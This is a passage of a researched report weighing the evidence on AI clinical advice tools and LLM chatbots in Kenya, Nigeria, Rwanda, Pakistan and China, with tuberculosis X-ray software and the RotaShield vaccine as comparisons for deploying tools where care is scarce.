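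Coaching also mattered. In the first month, before Penda began tracking and coaching clinicians, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could easily have been chance. After coaching started, the share of visits in the AI group that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. The share in which the first response was red also fell, from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes. Visits were longer with the AI, at a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0. The extra three minutes matter in a clinic where, as Njeri told Kim, her team may see five or six patients an hour.

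When Penda's staff phoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 40% of patients answered. Their answers may have reflected satisfaction as much as health. Patients whom raters judged to have received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those judged to have received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

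Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports, seven in the AI group and five in the other, and the quality team concluded that the tool's advice had not caused harm in any case. Two patients died. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician did not have the tool. The software, running in shadow mode, had produced several red alerts that called for a closer check of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician had the tool but may not have seen its red alerts because the display was unreliable in the first weeks. Korom and colleagues judged that both deaths might have been prevented if the clinicians had seen and followed the alerts.

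The first death recalls the women whom researchers left unscreened in India, but those researchers had much stronger reasons to expect that screening would help. Nobody in early 2025 knew whether these alerts improved care. Red alerts were also so common that one more in the logs would not have stood out. Still, the software had flagged a patient in danger, and the study's design kept the warning from the clinician.

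The study's sponsors had a lot to gain from a good result. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the raters. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten at Penda. OpenAI says in *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) that it also advised on the tool's further development. However, the raters did not know which group they were rating, the authors released their analysis code, and the paper reports the longer visits, the deaths and the lack of a clear benefit to patients.

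The widely quoted total of 39,849 visits appears to be a mistake. The two groups in the paper's table add up to 39,579. OpenAI's article gives 20,859 visits for the AI group where the paper has 20,589, and the swapped digits account for the whole difference. The error doesn't affect the main results, which come from the smaller rated sample.

### The randomised trial

The trial that followed was a better test of whether patients benefit. PATH published a summary of the plan, *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making*, in March 2025, before enrolment began. Researchers enrolled 9,691 patients. Of the 103 clinical officers who treated them, 52 had AI Consult and 51 did not.

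The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. After the follow-up calls, Kenyan family physicians who didn't know which group each patient was in decided which events counted as failures. The trial had far fewer missing answers than the earlier study, with under 1% of patients lost to follow-up.

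In the AI group, 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) had a treatment failure, compared with 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the comparison group. After statistical adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77, where 1 would mean no difference and a value below 1 means lower odds of failure in the AI group. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the true effect could be anything from a large reduction in failures to a small increase.

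The AI group had slightly more failures but a better adjusted result, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. In the earlier study, Penda had split the clinicians evenly within each clinic. In the trial, the Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the comparison group, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are sicker, or more likely to return, the raw totals partly reflect differences between clinics rather than between treatments.

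An invented example with two clinics shows how this works:

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics together | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The AI cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, but the AI group does worse overall because most of its patients came from the clinic with sicker people. The trial's adjusted analysis accounts for differences between clinics and between clinicians, so it is the better guide to the tool's effect. However, it relies on a statistical model to correct an uneven allocation, which is less convincing than an even split would have been. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI, but this is weaker support than it sounds because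 their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

Kim's article called the result "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. A reader could easily take this to mean that fewer patients in the AI group had treatment failures, when slightly more did.

### Why the trial could not settle the question

Before the trial, the researchers expected treatment to fail in 2% of patients without AI Consult and assumed that the tool would halve this to 1%. They aimed for 9,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting such a drop.

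They reached that target, but halving failures was a very optimistic assumption. Korom and colleagues had found 13% fewer treatment errors with intensive coaching, and many errors do no lasting harm. The comparison group's event rate of 2.0% was exactly what the calculation had assumed, so the main problem was the size of the expected benefit, although Agweyu and colleagues partly blame a lower event rate than anticipated.

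The adjusted estimate corresponds to five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1.5% would take about 40,000 patients by a rough calculation from the trial's own assumptions, or roughly a year of recruitment at the trial's pace. Bilal Mateen, PATH's chief AI officer and a senior author, told Kim that treatment failures are so rare in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Kim's article does not say what size of difference he meant.

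PATH hired two independent academics, who estimated that the trial would need more than 100,000 patients to measure hospital admissions and deaths. The researchers decided not to extend the trial because of the logistics and cost, after discussion with "relevant stakeholders" whom their report does not name.

That decision is understandable for deaths and admissions, but less so for treatment failure, where a trial about four times as large might have given an answer if the rough calculation is more accurate than Mateen's figure. The money was arguably available, since the Gates Foundation, which funded the trial, announced the $50 million Horizon 1000 programme in January 2026, the month after the journal received the trial report. The foundation had no role in the trial's analysis or publication, so the timing is not evidence that anyone ignored the result, but the programme went ahead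 before the public could read the best evidence on a tool of this kind.

### Alerts, notes and costs

The trial's panel of six Kenyan family physicians rated 918 of 1,000 red-alert replies as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284 cases. Since most of the advice was good, clinicians probably ignored too much of it rather than trusting it too much.

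These ratings measure how often a red alert was wrong, but not how often the tool missed a problem. Korom and colleagues provide some evidence on missed problems. Their raters found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of the visits that ended with a green tick for diagnosis, and a treatment error in 33.6% of those that ended with a green tick for treatment. Visits that ended in red had far more errors, so the colours are informative, but a clinician who takes green to mean that the plan is right will often be mistaken.

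Reviewers also judged the notes from 2,000 visits. Clinicians with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis, a full note and an appropriate treatment plan, with odds ratios of about 1.7 for all three. The same caution applies as in the earlier study. In addition, the software let clinicians copy parts of the model's suggestions into the record, so some of the text the reviewers rated may have been written by the AI.

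The treatment patients received differed little between the two groups. Among feverish patients, 76% in the AI group were given antibiotics, against 79% in the comparison group. There was no clear difference in incorrect malaria prescriptions, in new diagnoses or treatment of high blood pressure, or in the care of malnourished children. Some of these patient groups were small, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. Even so, a large improvement in treatment plans should have changed treatment more than this.

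The model cost 4 US cents per patient, not counting the record system, the engineers or any coaching. If the estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients is right, a clinic would spend about $8 on the model for each failure prevented, which would be excellent value. Antibiotics also cost about 15 cents less per patient on average in the AI group, which is more than the price of the model. The researchers calculated this saving after the trial, and it was one of several comparisons, so it needs confirming.

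The researchers recorded 27 hospital admissions and six deaths across the trial, and an independent review linked none of them to the tool. In the main analysis, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the comparison group were admitted or died. Even with no linked cases among about 4,700 patients, the true rate of such cases could be as high as roughly one in 1,600. Agweyu and colleagues warn against reading the lack of a difference between the groups as proof that care with the tool is as safe as care without it.

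The trial was more independent of OpenAI than the earlier study. OpenAI had no part in its design, analysis or publication, though it had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool. Penda chose OpenAI's model before OpenAI offered this support. Two of the trial's authors, Robert Korom and Sarah Kiptinness, hold stock options in Penda. They were also lead authors of the earlier study with OpenAI and co-authors of the review of version 1. Mateen told Kim that he is working to bring the tool to health systems around the world. If anything, these interests make the trial's finding of no significant benefit on its main outcome more credible.

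### How researchers and critics read the results

In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Mateen called the findings "reassuring but also sobering". His co-author Alastair Denniston pointed out that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up on their own, so even much better decisions may change outcomes only slightly. This is a good explanation of why benefits are hard to detect, but it also means supporters cannot assume large benefits that nobody has measured.

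Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, was more critical. In *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* (Okumu, 2026), he contrasted the excitement over the OpenAI study with another study of the same tool that had different results, and warned against "premature celebration". He wrote in March, before the trial report appeared, and the report largely supports his view. The first results to attract worldwide attention concerned errors in notes and came from the study that the model's supplier had paid for. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford medical researcher who was not involved, told Kim that the trial was important because it went beyond simulated tests. He thought that AI's biggest effect might come from giving more people timely care, which the trial did not measure.

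All three studies took place in one private urban network, so they cannot show whether the results would be better or worse in poorer clinics. In the trial report, Agweyu and colleagues suggest that Penda's high standards left little room for improvement. Korom and colleagues report that an earlier, rule-based program and other quality work had raised Penda clinicians' adherence to guidelines from the national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year. In the review of version 1, however, Agweyu and colleagues stress that Penda's clinicians could act on good advice because they had laboratories, medicines, training and a reliable record system. A rural health post might make more mistakes for the AI to catch but have fewer ways to correct them.

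All three studies used GPT-4o, which was about two years old when the trial report appeared in mid-2026. The exact release is uncertain, because the trial report gives it as May 2025 but enrolment began in April. OpenAI wrote in July 2025 that its models' scores on HealthBench, its own test of health answers, had doubled between GPT-4o and the later model o3. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to reason better and describe their results as a benchmark for one moment in time.

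A newer model would probably give fewer bad replies, but patients might not benefit much more, because clinicians already left a lot of good advice unused. If a clinic changed the model, some of the safety evidence would also no longer apply, since the panel rated GPT-4o working with Penda's instructions.

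## What have field evaluations elsewhere found?

Outside Penda's clinics, researchers have mostly tested LLMs on written questions, and the models have done very well. The results are less impressive in tests closer to ordinary care. Few studies have involved patients, and almost none have tracked whether those patients got better.

### Tests on written cases

Rwanda's community health workers have little clinical training and often nobody to ask for advice. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs could help. They trained 101 of these workers in four districts to describe typical patients and record questions about them in Kinyarwanda. Nurses accepted 5,609 of the 7,143 recordings. Rwandan general practitioners and senior nurses answered the questions, and so did five LLMs. Experts then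 scored the answers to 506 questions on 11 measures, including whether an answer left out anything important and whether it suited local conditions.

Every model scored higher than the clinicians. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini-2 averaged about 4.5 out of 5, and Gemini-2 scored 0.83 points more than the general practitioners. A model's answer cost less than half a US cent, compared with $5.43 for a general practitioner's, though the researchers think they paid more than a health service would.

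Four of the five models also coped with Kinyarwanda better than critics feared. On 105 questions in Kinyarwanda, they lost only 0.15 points on average and still beat the clinicians. The fifth, a specialised medical model called Meditron, produced nothing usable. The questions were cleaner than those a model would get in a village, because nurses had thrown out about a fifth of the recordings as incomplete, unclear or inaudible, and linguists had corrected the software's transcripts of the rest. The experts also seemed to prefer the models' long, structured answers to the clinicians' short ones, but long answers may not suit a health worker in a patient's house.

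*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* reports a similar advantage for LLMs on written cases in Kenya.

*Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Moosa, Malumi and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-3.5 with 12 doctors, 12 nurses and 12 community health extension workers in Lagos. Each person answered 15 questions from local women twice, once with their usual resources and once with ChatGPT. A panel of clinicians rated the assisted answers higher on every measure, though safety barely changed because it was already good. Staff who were not doctors gained the most. The extension workers were also less likely than doctors and nurses to disagree with ChatGPT, so the people it helped most may be the least likely to catch its mistakes. The Gates Foundation paid for the study, and mDoc, a company that sells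 AI-enabled health coaching in Nigeria, ran it.

Two trials in Pakistan found both a benefit and a risk in giving doctors AI advice. In a randomised trial of 58 doctors, those using GPT-4o scored 71% for diagnostic reasoning, against 43% for those using conventional resources, according to LUMS, a university in Lahore. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that all the doctors had been trained to use LLMs. In the other trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers deliberately put errors into some of the AI's advice. Doctors who saw the flawed advice scored about 73%, against 85% for those who saw only correct advice, so their training had not taught them to spot the errors reliably.

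People without medical training find it even harder to use a good model well. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), researchers gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use an LLM or any source they liked. The models alone named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but people using them did so only about a third of the time, no better than the other group. The participants lived in Britain, but users of the free health advisor that Gates wants for Africa would also have to know what to tell it.

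Researchers presented ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, with cases of unstable angina or asthma in 384 simulated consultations (UNSW, 2025). It diagnosed 77% correctly, outperforming Chinese primary care providers, but recommended unnecessary laboratory tests in 92% of consultations and unsuitable medicines in 58%. Patients who pay for each test and medicine might be better off with a slightly less accurate provider that recommends fewer unneeded ones.

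### Advice on real patients

The most informative study outside Kenya took place in Kano, the Nigerian city where Pfizer tested Trovan. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, enrolled 660 patients at two private clinics, with funding from the Gates Foundation and the World Bank. Ethics committees at Yale University and in Kano State approved the study, and each patient consented.

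A community health extension worker examined each patient and wrote a plan. An LLM commented on the plan, and the worker could then revise it. A doctor separately examined and treated the patient, so the AI's advice could not hurt anyone. Afterwards the doctor compared the worker's two plans without being told which one the worker had written with the AI's help. The researchers also ran laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infections and anaemia.

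The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the tool helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. But the doctors found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the AI lowered that share by only about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The share of plans that lacked a needed medicine fell from about 38% to 36%.

The findings on laboratory testing were no more encouraging. With the AI, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests, which was an improvement because they had been ordering more than twice as many as the doctors. But they ordered more tests for anaemia and urinary infections without finding significantly more cases.

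Abaluck and colleagues then asked academic doctors to read the notes of 59 patients, mostly cases where the treating doctor had seen serious harm or a big change between the plans. The academic doctors thought the AI had cut the share of plans with errors from 63% to about 48%. The treating doctors thought it had cut the share for the same patients from 93% to about 90%. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic doctors may have understood the long-term risks better, or the treating doctors may have known that a patient was unlikely to keep up a more aggressive treatment.

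Either way, this weakens the evidence from Nairobi. AI Consult's best results came from doctors who read notes, and in Kano the doctors who only read notes were much more impressed than those who had met the patient.

The Kano study also tested whether health workers would filter out bad advice. The LLM made almost four recommendations per patient. About as many would have moved the health worker's plan further from the doctor's tests and prescriptions as would have moved it closer. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones. When the researchers gave the LLM the symptoms the doctor had recorded, its advice improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'.

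The Kenyan researchers suggested that Penda's high standards left little room for the AI to help. The Kano results count against that explanation, because the health workers there made many mistakes and the AI fixed few of them.

Two other projects observe health workers in the field. One, a pilot in four Ugandan districts, used AI to help track illnesses that cause fever. *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the system largely agreed with the judgments of Village Health Teams, who are volunteer health workers. That is reassuring if the teams are right, but software that copied their mistakes would also agree with them. Laboratory tests would show whether the teams' judgments were correct.

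*Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan to record and transcribe real consultations by community health workers in two districts of Rwanda. This should show how much worse the models perform on ordinary conversation than on cleaned-up questions.

### Randomised trials of patient chatbots

In January 2026, a team led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences and Peking Union Medical College published two large trials of chatbots, with co-authors from Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat. Both chatbots ran on a small version of GPT-4.

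Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two large hospitals in western China to use a chatbot before seeing a specialist, to use it with help from staff, or not to use it. The chatbot asked about symptoms and wrote a report for the specialist. Patients did equally well with and without staff help. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes when patients had used the chatbot alone, compared with 4.4 minutes without it. Including the time specialists spent reading the reports, the saving was about a quarter. Patients spent 3.5 minutes with the chatbot, which is more time than the doctors saved.

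Specialists rated the chatbot's reports far more useful than the usual ones, but the usual ones contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any summary would have been rated higher. Patients also said communication was easier, though they knew which group they were in. The specialists' notes looked much the same in all the groups, which suggests they were not just copying the chatbot. Nobody measured whether the patients' health improved. A shorter visit could mean that the doctor started better informed, or that the patient had less chance to mention something the chatbot never asked about.

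The other trial provides less evidence about chatbots than its size suggests, because everyone in it used the chatbot. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, recruited 2,113 people in 11 provinces, 59% of them rural, and randomised only whether they first watched short training videos on how to talk to it. The main outcome was how well people understood their health needs, which assessors judged from the conversations on a five-point scale. The video group scored 2.95 and the other group 2.34. People's own ratings of their understanding hardly differed between the groups.

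The researchers had wanted to compare the chatbot with ordinary care, but there were too few doctors and many did not want to be recorded. They instead compared it with recordings of 110 clinic visits and 110 online consultations, and assessors rated the chatbot higher on diagnosis and choice of tests. The comparison was not randomized, and clinicians had examined the patient in 39% of the clinic visits, which a chatbot cannot do. Li and colleagues also report that every reply was safe and free of invented facts. The conversations ran to more than 21,000 turns, so a perfect score probably reflects the limits of the checks more than the quality of the chatbot.

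### Tuberculosis X-rays

AI that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis was adopted more slowly. Researchers had tested the software for roughly a decade before the World Health Organization recommended it in 2021 as an alternative to a human reader for people aged 15 and over. In one of the largest comparisons, Zhi Zhen Qin and colleagues ran five commercial products on X-rays from almost 24,000 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh, and all five did better than the local radiologists. The $170 million the Global Fund has put into AI screening over four years therefore pays for a tool whose errors are fairly well known.

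In the evaluations that WHO reviewed, the software caught about 90% of tuberculosis cases, but it also wrongly flagged between a third and three-quarters of people without the disease, depending on the product and the place. Suppose a mobile clinic screens 1,000 people, 10 of whom have tuberculosis, with software that catches 90% of cases and correctly clears 60% of healthy people. It will flag nine of the 10 patients and 396 healthy people. A laboratory test can then show which of those 405 have tuberculosis, but the tenth patient will go home without that test. In Dhaka, the products also did worse on older people and on people who had previously had tuberculosis, probably because old scars look like active disease.

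Even so, LLM sponsors are in a much worse position. The software answers one question, so a health ministry can choose how many healthy people to test in order to miss fewer patients. An LLM that comments on every complaint has no single error rate to adjust.

The evidence also covers only the uses that researchers tested. In October 2026 the US government committed about 4.35 billion Ugandan shillings to a programme that placed ten AI-powered portable X-ray machines in private health facilities, according to *US brings sh4.35b AI-powered portable X-ray technology to Uganda* (Ruhweza, 2026). Jessica Healey, a senior American diplomat in Kampala, called the technology "proven". That is a fair description of the better products for tuberculosis in adults, but clinics would need different evidence for broken ribs or sick infants.

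### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Accurate software can still work poorly in a clinic. Google had built a system that detected diabetic eye disease in photographs about as accurately as specialists. Emma Beede and colleagues at the company then watched nurses use it in 11 Thai clinics and published their findings in 2020. The system rejected 21% of the photographs as too poor to read, often because nurses had taken them in badly lit rooms. Slow internet connections held up the queue. Patients whose photographs the system rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, and some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study to spare them a needless trip.

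Later results were more encouraging. In 2022 a team led by Paisan Ruamviboonsuk, a Thai eye specialist, reported on 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The system caught 91% of sight-threatening cases, while the specialists who reviewed the photographs caught 85%. Google later licensed the system to companies in Thailand and India. The early failures turned out to be problems that people could fix once someone had gone to the clinics to look into them.

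The Chinese chatbot team learned the same thing in a pilot, when poor connections kept 6 of 10 people in mountainous areas from finishing a consultation. They redesigned the software to work on weak networks before starting the trial.

### What the studies measured, and where

Ten of the LLM studies above took place in Africa or Asia: three each in Nigeria and China, two in Pakistan, and one each in Rwanda and Kenya. None of the ten was in India. Four were randomised trials, two in China and two in Pakistan. The table lists the main studies, including a comparison in Nigeria of models with and without extra local training (Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues, 2026).

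| Study | Who took part | Comparison | Outcome | Funded or run by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rutunda and colleagues, Rwanda | 101 community health workers | Five LLMs and local clinicians | Ratings of written answers | PATH, Digital Umuganda |
| Moosa and colleagues, Nigeria | 36 health workers | With and without ChatGPT | Ratings of written answers | Gates Foundation, mDoc |
| Ajibade and colleagues, Nigeria | Two doctors rating answers to 200 questions | Models with and without local training | Ratings of written answers | HelpMum, a Nigerian health organisation |
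| LUMS, Pakistan | 58 doctors | With and without GPT-4o | Diagnostic reasoning score | LUMS |
| Abaluck and colleagues, Nigeria | 660 patients | Plans before and after AI advice | Doctors' ratings, laboratory tests | Gates Foundation, World Bank |
| Tao and colleagues, China | 2,069 patients | Chatbot or no chatbot | Length of visit, ratings | Peking Union Medical College, with Tencent staff |
| Li and colleagues, China | 2,113 residents | Chatbot with or without training videos | Rated understanding of health needs | Peking Union Medical College, with Tencent staff |

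None of the ten evaluations measured whether patients recovered. The evidence on recovery still comes from Penda, where the trial by Agweyu and colleagues found no clear benefit.

The Gates Foundation funded that trial and two of the three Nigerian studies, and it is also paying for the rollout of such tools. Its funding doesn't seem to have made the findings more favourable, since the Kenyan and Kano studies are the most sobering. The greater risk is that one organisation's priorities determine which questions researchers ask and which trials are large enough to answer them.

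The studies also leave out the clinics that matter most. Penda and the Kano clinics are private and urban, and the Chinese hospitals are large teaching hospitals. The Rwandan study used health workers from the public system but involved no patients. Nobody has reported what happens to patients when an LLM advises the only nurse at a rural public health post, the setting sponsors mention most often. The little evidence available hints at smaller benefits there. In China, the training videos helped rural people less than urban people, and older people and those who read poorly often preferred to speak, which makes speech recognition in local languages as important as the model.

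Training a model on local material does not reliably solve this. Ajibade and colleagues gave a small open model extra training on Nigerian health questions. Two Nigerian doctors found that this halved the serious problems in its advice on pregnancy but almost tripled them in its advice on vaccines. A Nigerian doctor had written about a third of the pregnancy material, while another AI had generated most of the vaccine material from websites. When Tao and colleagues trained their chatbot on recordings of real Chinese consultations, it picked up the clinicians' bad habits. It failed to give a diagnosis in 30% of simulated cases and became less friendly. Kenya's regulator wants AI tools to be trained on Kenyan data, but it would learn more about their safety by requiring tests on Kenyan patients.

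## Can a lower standard be fair where care is scarce?

Studies so far show that AI advice can improve what health workers write down, but none has shown that patients recover more often as a result. A country with enough doctors loses little by waiting for better evidence. Supporters of early deployment argue that a country short of clinicians loses far more, so it should not have to wait for evidence that meets a standard designed for richer countries.

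### The cost of waiting

Vota (2025), in *When Does NOT Using AI in LMIC Healthcare Become Unethical?*, argues that withholding generative AI from poorer health systems will soon be as indefensible as withholding any other life-saving treatment. He writes that patients in many places are choosing between AI-assisted care and no care. His conditions include that the AI must demonstrably outperform the alternatives people actually have, and that local communities should help design it.

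The argument requires AI only to be better than the care the patient would otherwise get, not as good as a good doctor. In Nairobi, a panel of doctors had safety concerns about 37% of the notes that Penda's clinicians wrote before seeing any AI advice. If a tool could have corrected some of those plans, patients were also harmed each month they went without it. When software gives bad advice and a child dies, an investigator may find the advice in a log, but nobody records the deaths that a tool would have prevented if a regulator had approved it a year earlier. Regulators therefore get blamed for approving a harmful tool but not for delaying a useful one. The critics of the zidovudine trials made a similar point about delay when they blamed governments for introducing short courses five years late.

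But "AI or nothing" describes only some of the current programmes. It fits the X-ray software in Chad and perhaps a parent with a phone at night. The typical clinic that Horizon 1000 wants to reach has a nurse, so the relevant comparison is between the nurse alone and the nurse with software. Vota also relies heavily on diagnostic tests, such as one in which he says a Microsoft system was four times as accurate as physicians, but the studies in Kano and Britain found that much of a model's skill can be lost before it affects the patient's treatment.

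Chris Zielinski, a reader of Vota's article, objected that a patient can seek redress when a human makes an error, but that AI cannot take responsibility. He also asked how AI would save staff if a trained person has to supervise it. With decision support, the nurse is already there, and the tool can help without replacing anyone. His question is harder to answer for chatbots that advise patients directly, because they save the most staff time when nobody supervises them.

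### A hypothetical example

Some invented numbers show when a shortage of good care strengthens the case for a tool. The baseline error rate is the share of patients whom a clinician's mistake would harm without the tool. The tool prevents some of these errors but also harms some patients who would otherwise have been fine:

Net benefit = (baseline error rate × share of errors prevented) − new harm

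Suppose the tool prevents 15% of errors and newly harms 0.5% of patients. An overstretched clinic harms 10% of its patients through error, and a well-staffed one harms 2%. For every 1,000 patients, the results are:

| | Overstretched clinic | Well-staffed clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients harmed without the tool | 100 | 20 |
| Harm the tool prevents | 15 | 3 |
| New harm from the tool | 5 | 5 |
| Overall effect | 10 fewer harmed | 2 more harmed |

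The first clinic gains 1 percentage point and the second loses 0.2. The tool breaks even at a baseline error rate of about 3.3%, which is 0.5 divided by 0.15. One regulator could approve the tool and another reject it after reading the same trial report, and both could be right.

The example assumes that the tool works equally well in both clinics, which is doubtful. An overstretched nurse has less time to read the advice, and the medicine it recommends may be out of stock. In the Kano study, the AI corrected hardly any of the health workers' many errors. If the tool prevented only 4% of errors in the overstretched clinic, it would do slightly more harm than good there (0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1). The tool could also cause more new harm there, because no second clinician is around to catch a bad suggestion.

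The formula also counts every harm equally. A tool that prevented 15 rashes and caused five deaths would show a net benefit in the table, so a real assessment would have to weight errors by severity.

### RotaShield

The rotavirus vaccine withdrawn in the United States in 1999 is a good example of a product that deserves different verdicts in different countries. Rotavirus infects nearly every child by the age of five and can cause severe diarrhoea. Most of the children it kills die of dehydration, so deaths are few where parents can get fluids and a hospital bed.

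The American company Wyeth won US approval for its rotavirus vaccine, RotaShield, in August 1998. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* reports that in earlier trials of rotavirus vaccines, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, an obstruction in which the bowel folds in on itself, compared with one of 4,633 who received a placebo. The difference was not statistically significant, and Wyeth listed the condition as a possible side effect. About 600,000 American children received the vaccine over the next nine months. Doctors then began to report cases of intussusception. In July 1999 CDC told them to stop using the vaccine, and Wyeth withdrew it that October.

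The CDC estimated that the vaccine caused one or two extra cases of intussusception per 10,000 infants. The Los Angeles Times' *After Decades, Developing World Is Still Waiting for a Vital Vaccine* gives a risk of one in 30,000, but that is per dose, and the average child had received more than two doses.

Rotavirus killed 20 to 60 people a year in the United States, where health officials believed that giving children fluids by mouth could prevent most severe complications. In Africa and Asia, it killed about 500,000 children a year (Bhan and Green, 2011, *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost*). The bioethicist Charles Weijer calculated that even in the worst case, the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield would have caused 2,000 to 3,000 deaths a year worldwide, when the virus was killing 600,000. He called it "imperialistic" to impose the American standard on a country where one in 200 children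 died of the virus (VAX Report, *Vaccines enter battle against an intestinal virus*).

His conclusion holds even under much more pessimistic assumptions about the vaccine. At one death per 200 children, a group of 10,000 would lose about 50 to rotavirus. If RotaShield prevented only half of these deaths, it would save 25 children. It would cause one or two bowel obstructions, and even if there were two and both were fatal, 23 more children would survive.

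The American decision was closer. With about four million births a year, universal vaccination would have caused roughly 400 to 800 obstructions annually and prevented at most 60 deaths. Most infants recover from an obstruction if treated promptly, and the vaccine would also have prevented many of the roughly 50,000 hospital stays that rotavirus caused each year. But the vaccine would have put healthy babies at risk of emergency surgery to prevent an illness that American hospitals could usually treat.

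### Why poorer countries did not use it

Health ministers from developing countries discussed RotaShield at a WHO meeting in February 2000, and some were reluctant to use it. MIT Technology Review's *The Vaccine That Almost Wasn't* (2005) attributes this largely to missing evidence. The ministers knew the vaccine's risk but not how well it would protect children in their countries. Wyeth had run most of its trials in the US and Finland, and oral vaccines often produce a weaker immune response in poor countries, perhaps because of malnutrition.

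They also had political reasons. According to the Los Angeles Times, officials in Africa and Asia feared people would see their countries as a "dumping ground" for a product the rich world had thrown away. A minister who approved the vaccine would have had to defend that decision whenever a child had a bowel obstruction, to parents who knew Americans had stopped using it.

A side effect can also be more dangerous in the places that most need the product. An obstruction that an American radiologist can often correct without surgery may kill a child who lives a day's journey from a hospital. Merck, which was developing a rival vaccine, tested it only where it was confident that doctors could detect and treat the complication quickly. This added danger doesn't overturn Weijer's conclusion, because his worst case allowed for many deaths.

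In any case, the ministers soon had no choice, because Wyeth stopped manufacturing the vaccine. *The first rotavirus vaccine and the politics of acceptable risk* describes the effect abroad as a foreseen but unintended consequence of the American decisions. The committee that advised the US government was judging the vaccine for American infants, but its judgment largely determined whether other countries could use it.

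Bhan and Green write that the failure to test and deploy RotaShield in developing countries may have led to millions of deaths. That is probably too much to blame on the withdrawal alone. Two safer vaccines, Merck's RotaTeq and GSK's Rotarix, were on sale by 2006, yet by July 2011 no low-income country had added either to its immunisation programme. RotaShield had cost $38 a dose in the US, and each child needed three doses, so poor countries would have had trouble paying for it too. Still, with half a million deaths a year, even a modest delay meant many more deaths.

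Local trials of the later vaccines showed that the ministers had been right to ask for local evidence. *The Rotavirus Vaccine Story* (Glass, Tate and colleagues, 2021) reports that the vaccines prevented 85% to 95% of severe cases in richer countries but only 50% to 64% in Africa and Asia. The WHO still recommended them for all children in 2009, because even a moderately effective vaccine against such a common cause of death saves many lives.

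After the February 2000 meeting, WHO officials asked GSK to develop its vaccine for rich and poor countries in parallel, so that the developing world would not lack data again. GSK eventually decided to reverse the industry's usual order and launch in developing countries first. Mexico licensed Rotarix in July 2004, well before Europe or the US. By then GSK had enrolled some 63,000 infants in a safety trial in Finland and 11 Latin American countries, so the first patients did not get an untested, unmonitored product. But Mexico was not the neediest place to start. GSK first sold the vaccine there to private paediatricians, and Latin America attracted the company partly because its governments could pay.

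### Different verdicts or less evidence?

Defenders of early deployment often treat two different claims as one. The first is that countries with different needs may reach different conclusions from the same evidence. The second is that a country in greater need may accept less evidence.

The case of the RotaShield vaccine strongly supports different verdicts in different countries. A country where rotavirus kills one child in 200 and a country where it kills almost none can both require that benefits outweigh harms and still reach opposite conclusions. A newer example is giving an antibiotic to whole communities to reduce child deaths. A bioethicist interviewed for *Ethical challenges in mass drug administration for reducing childhood mortality* said that nobody would recommend this in New York, mainly because New York has alternatives.

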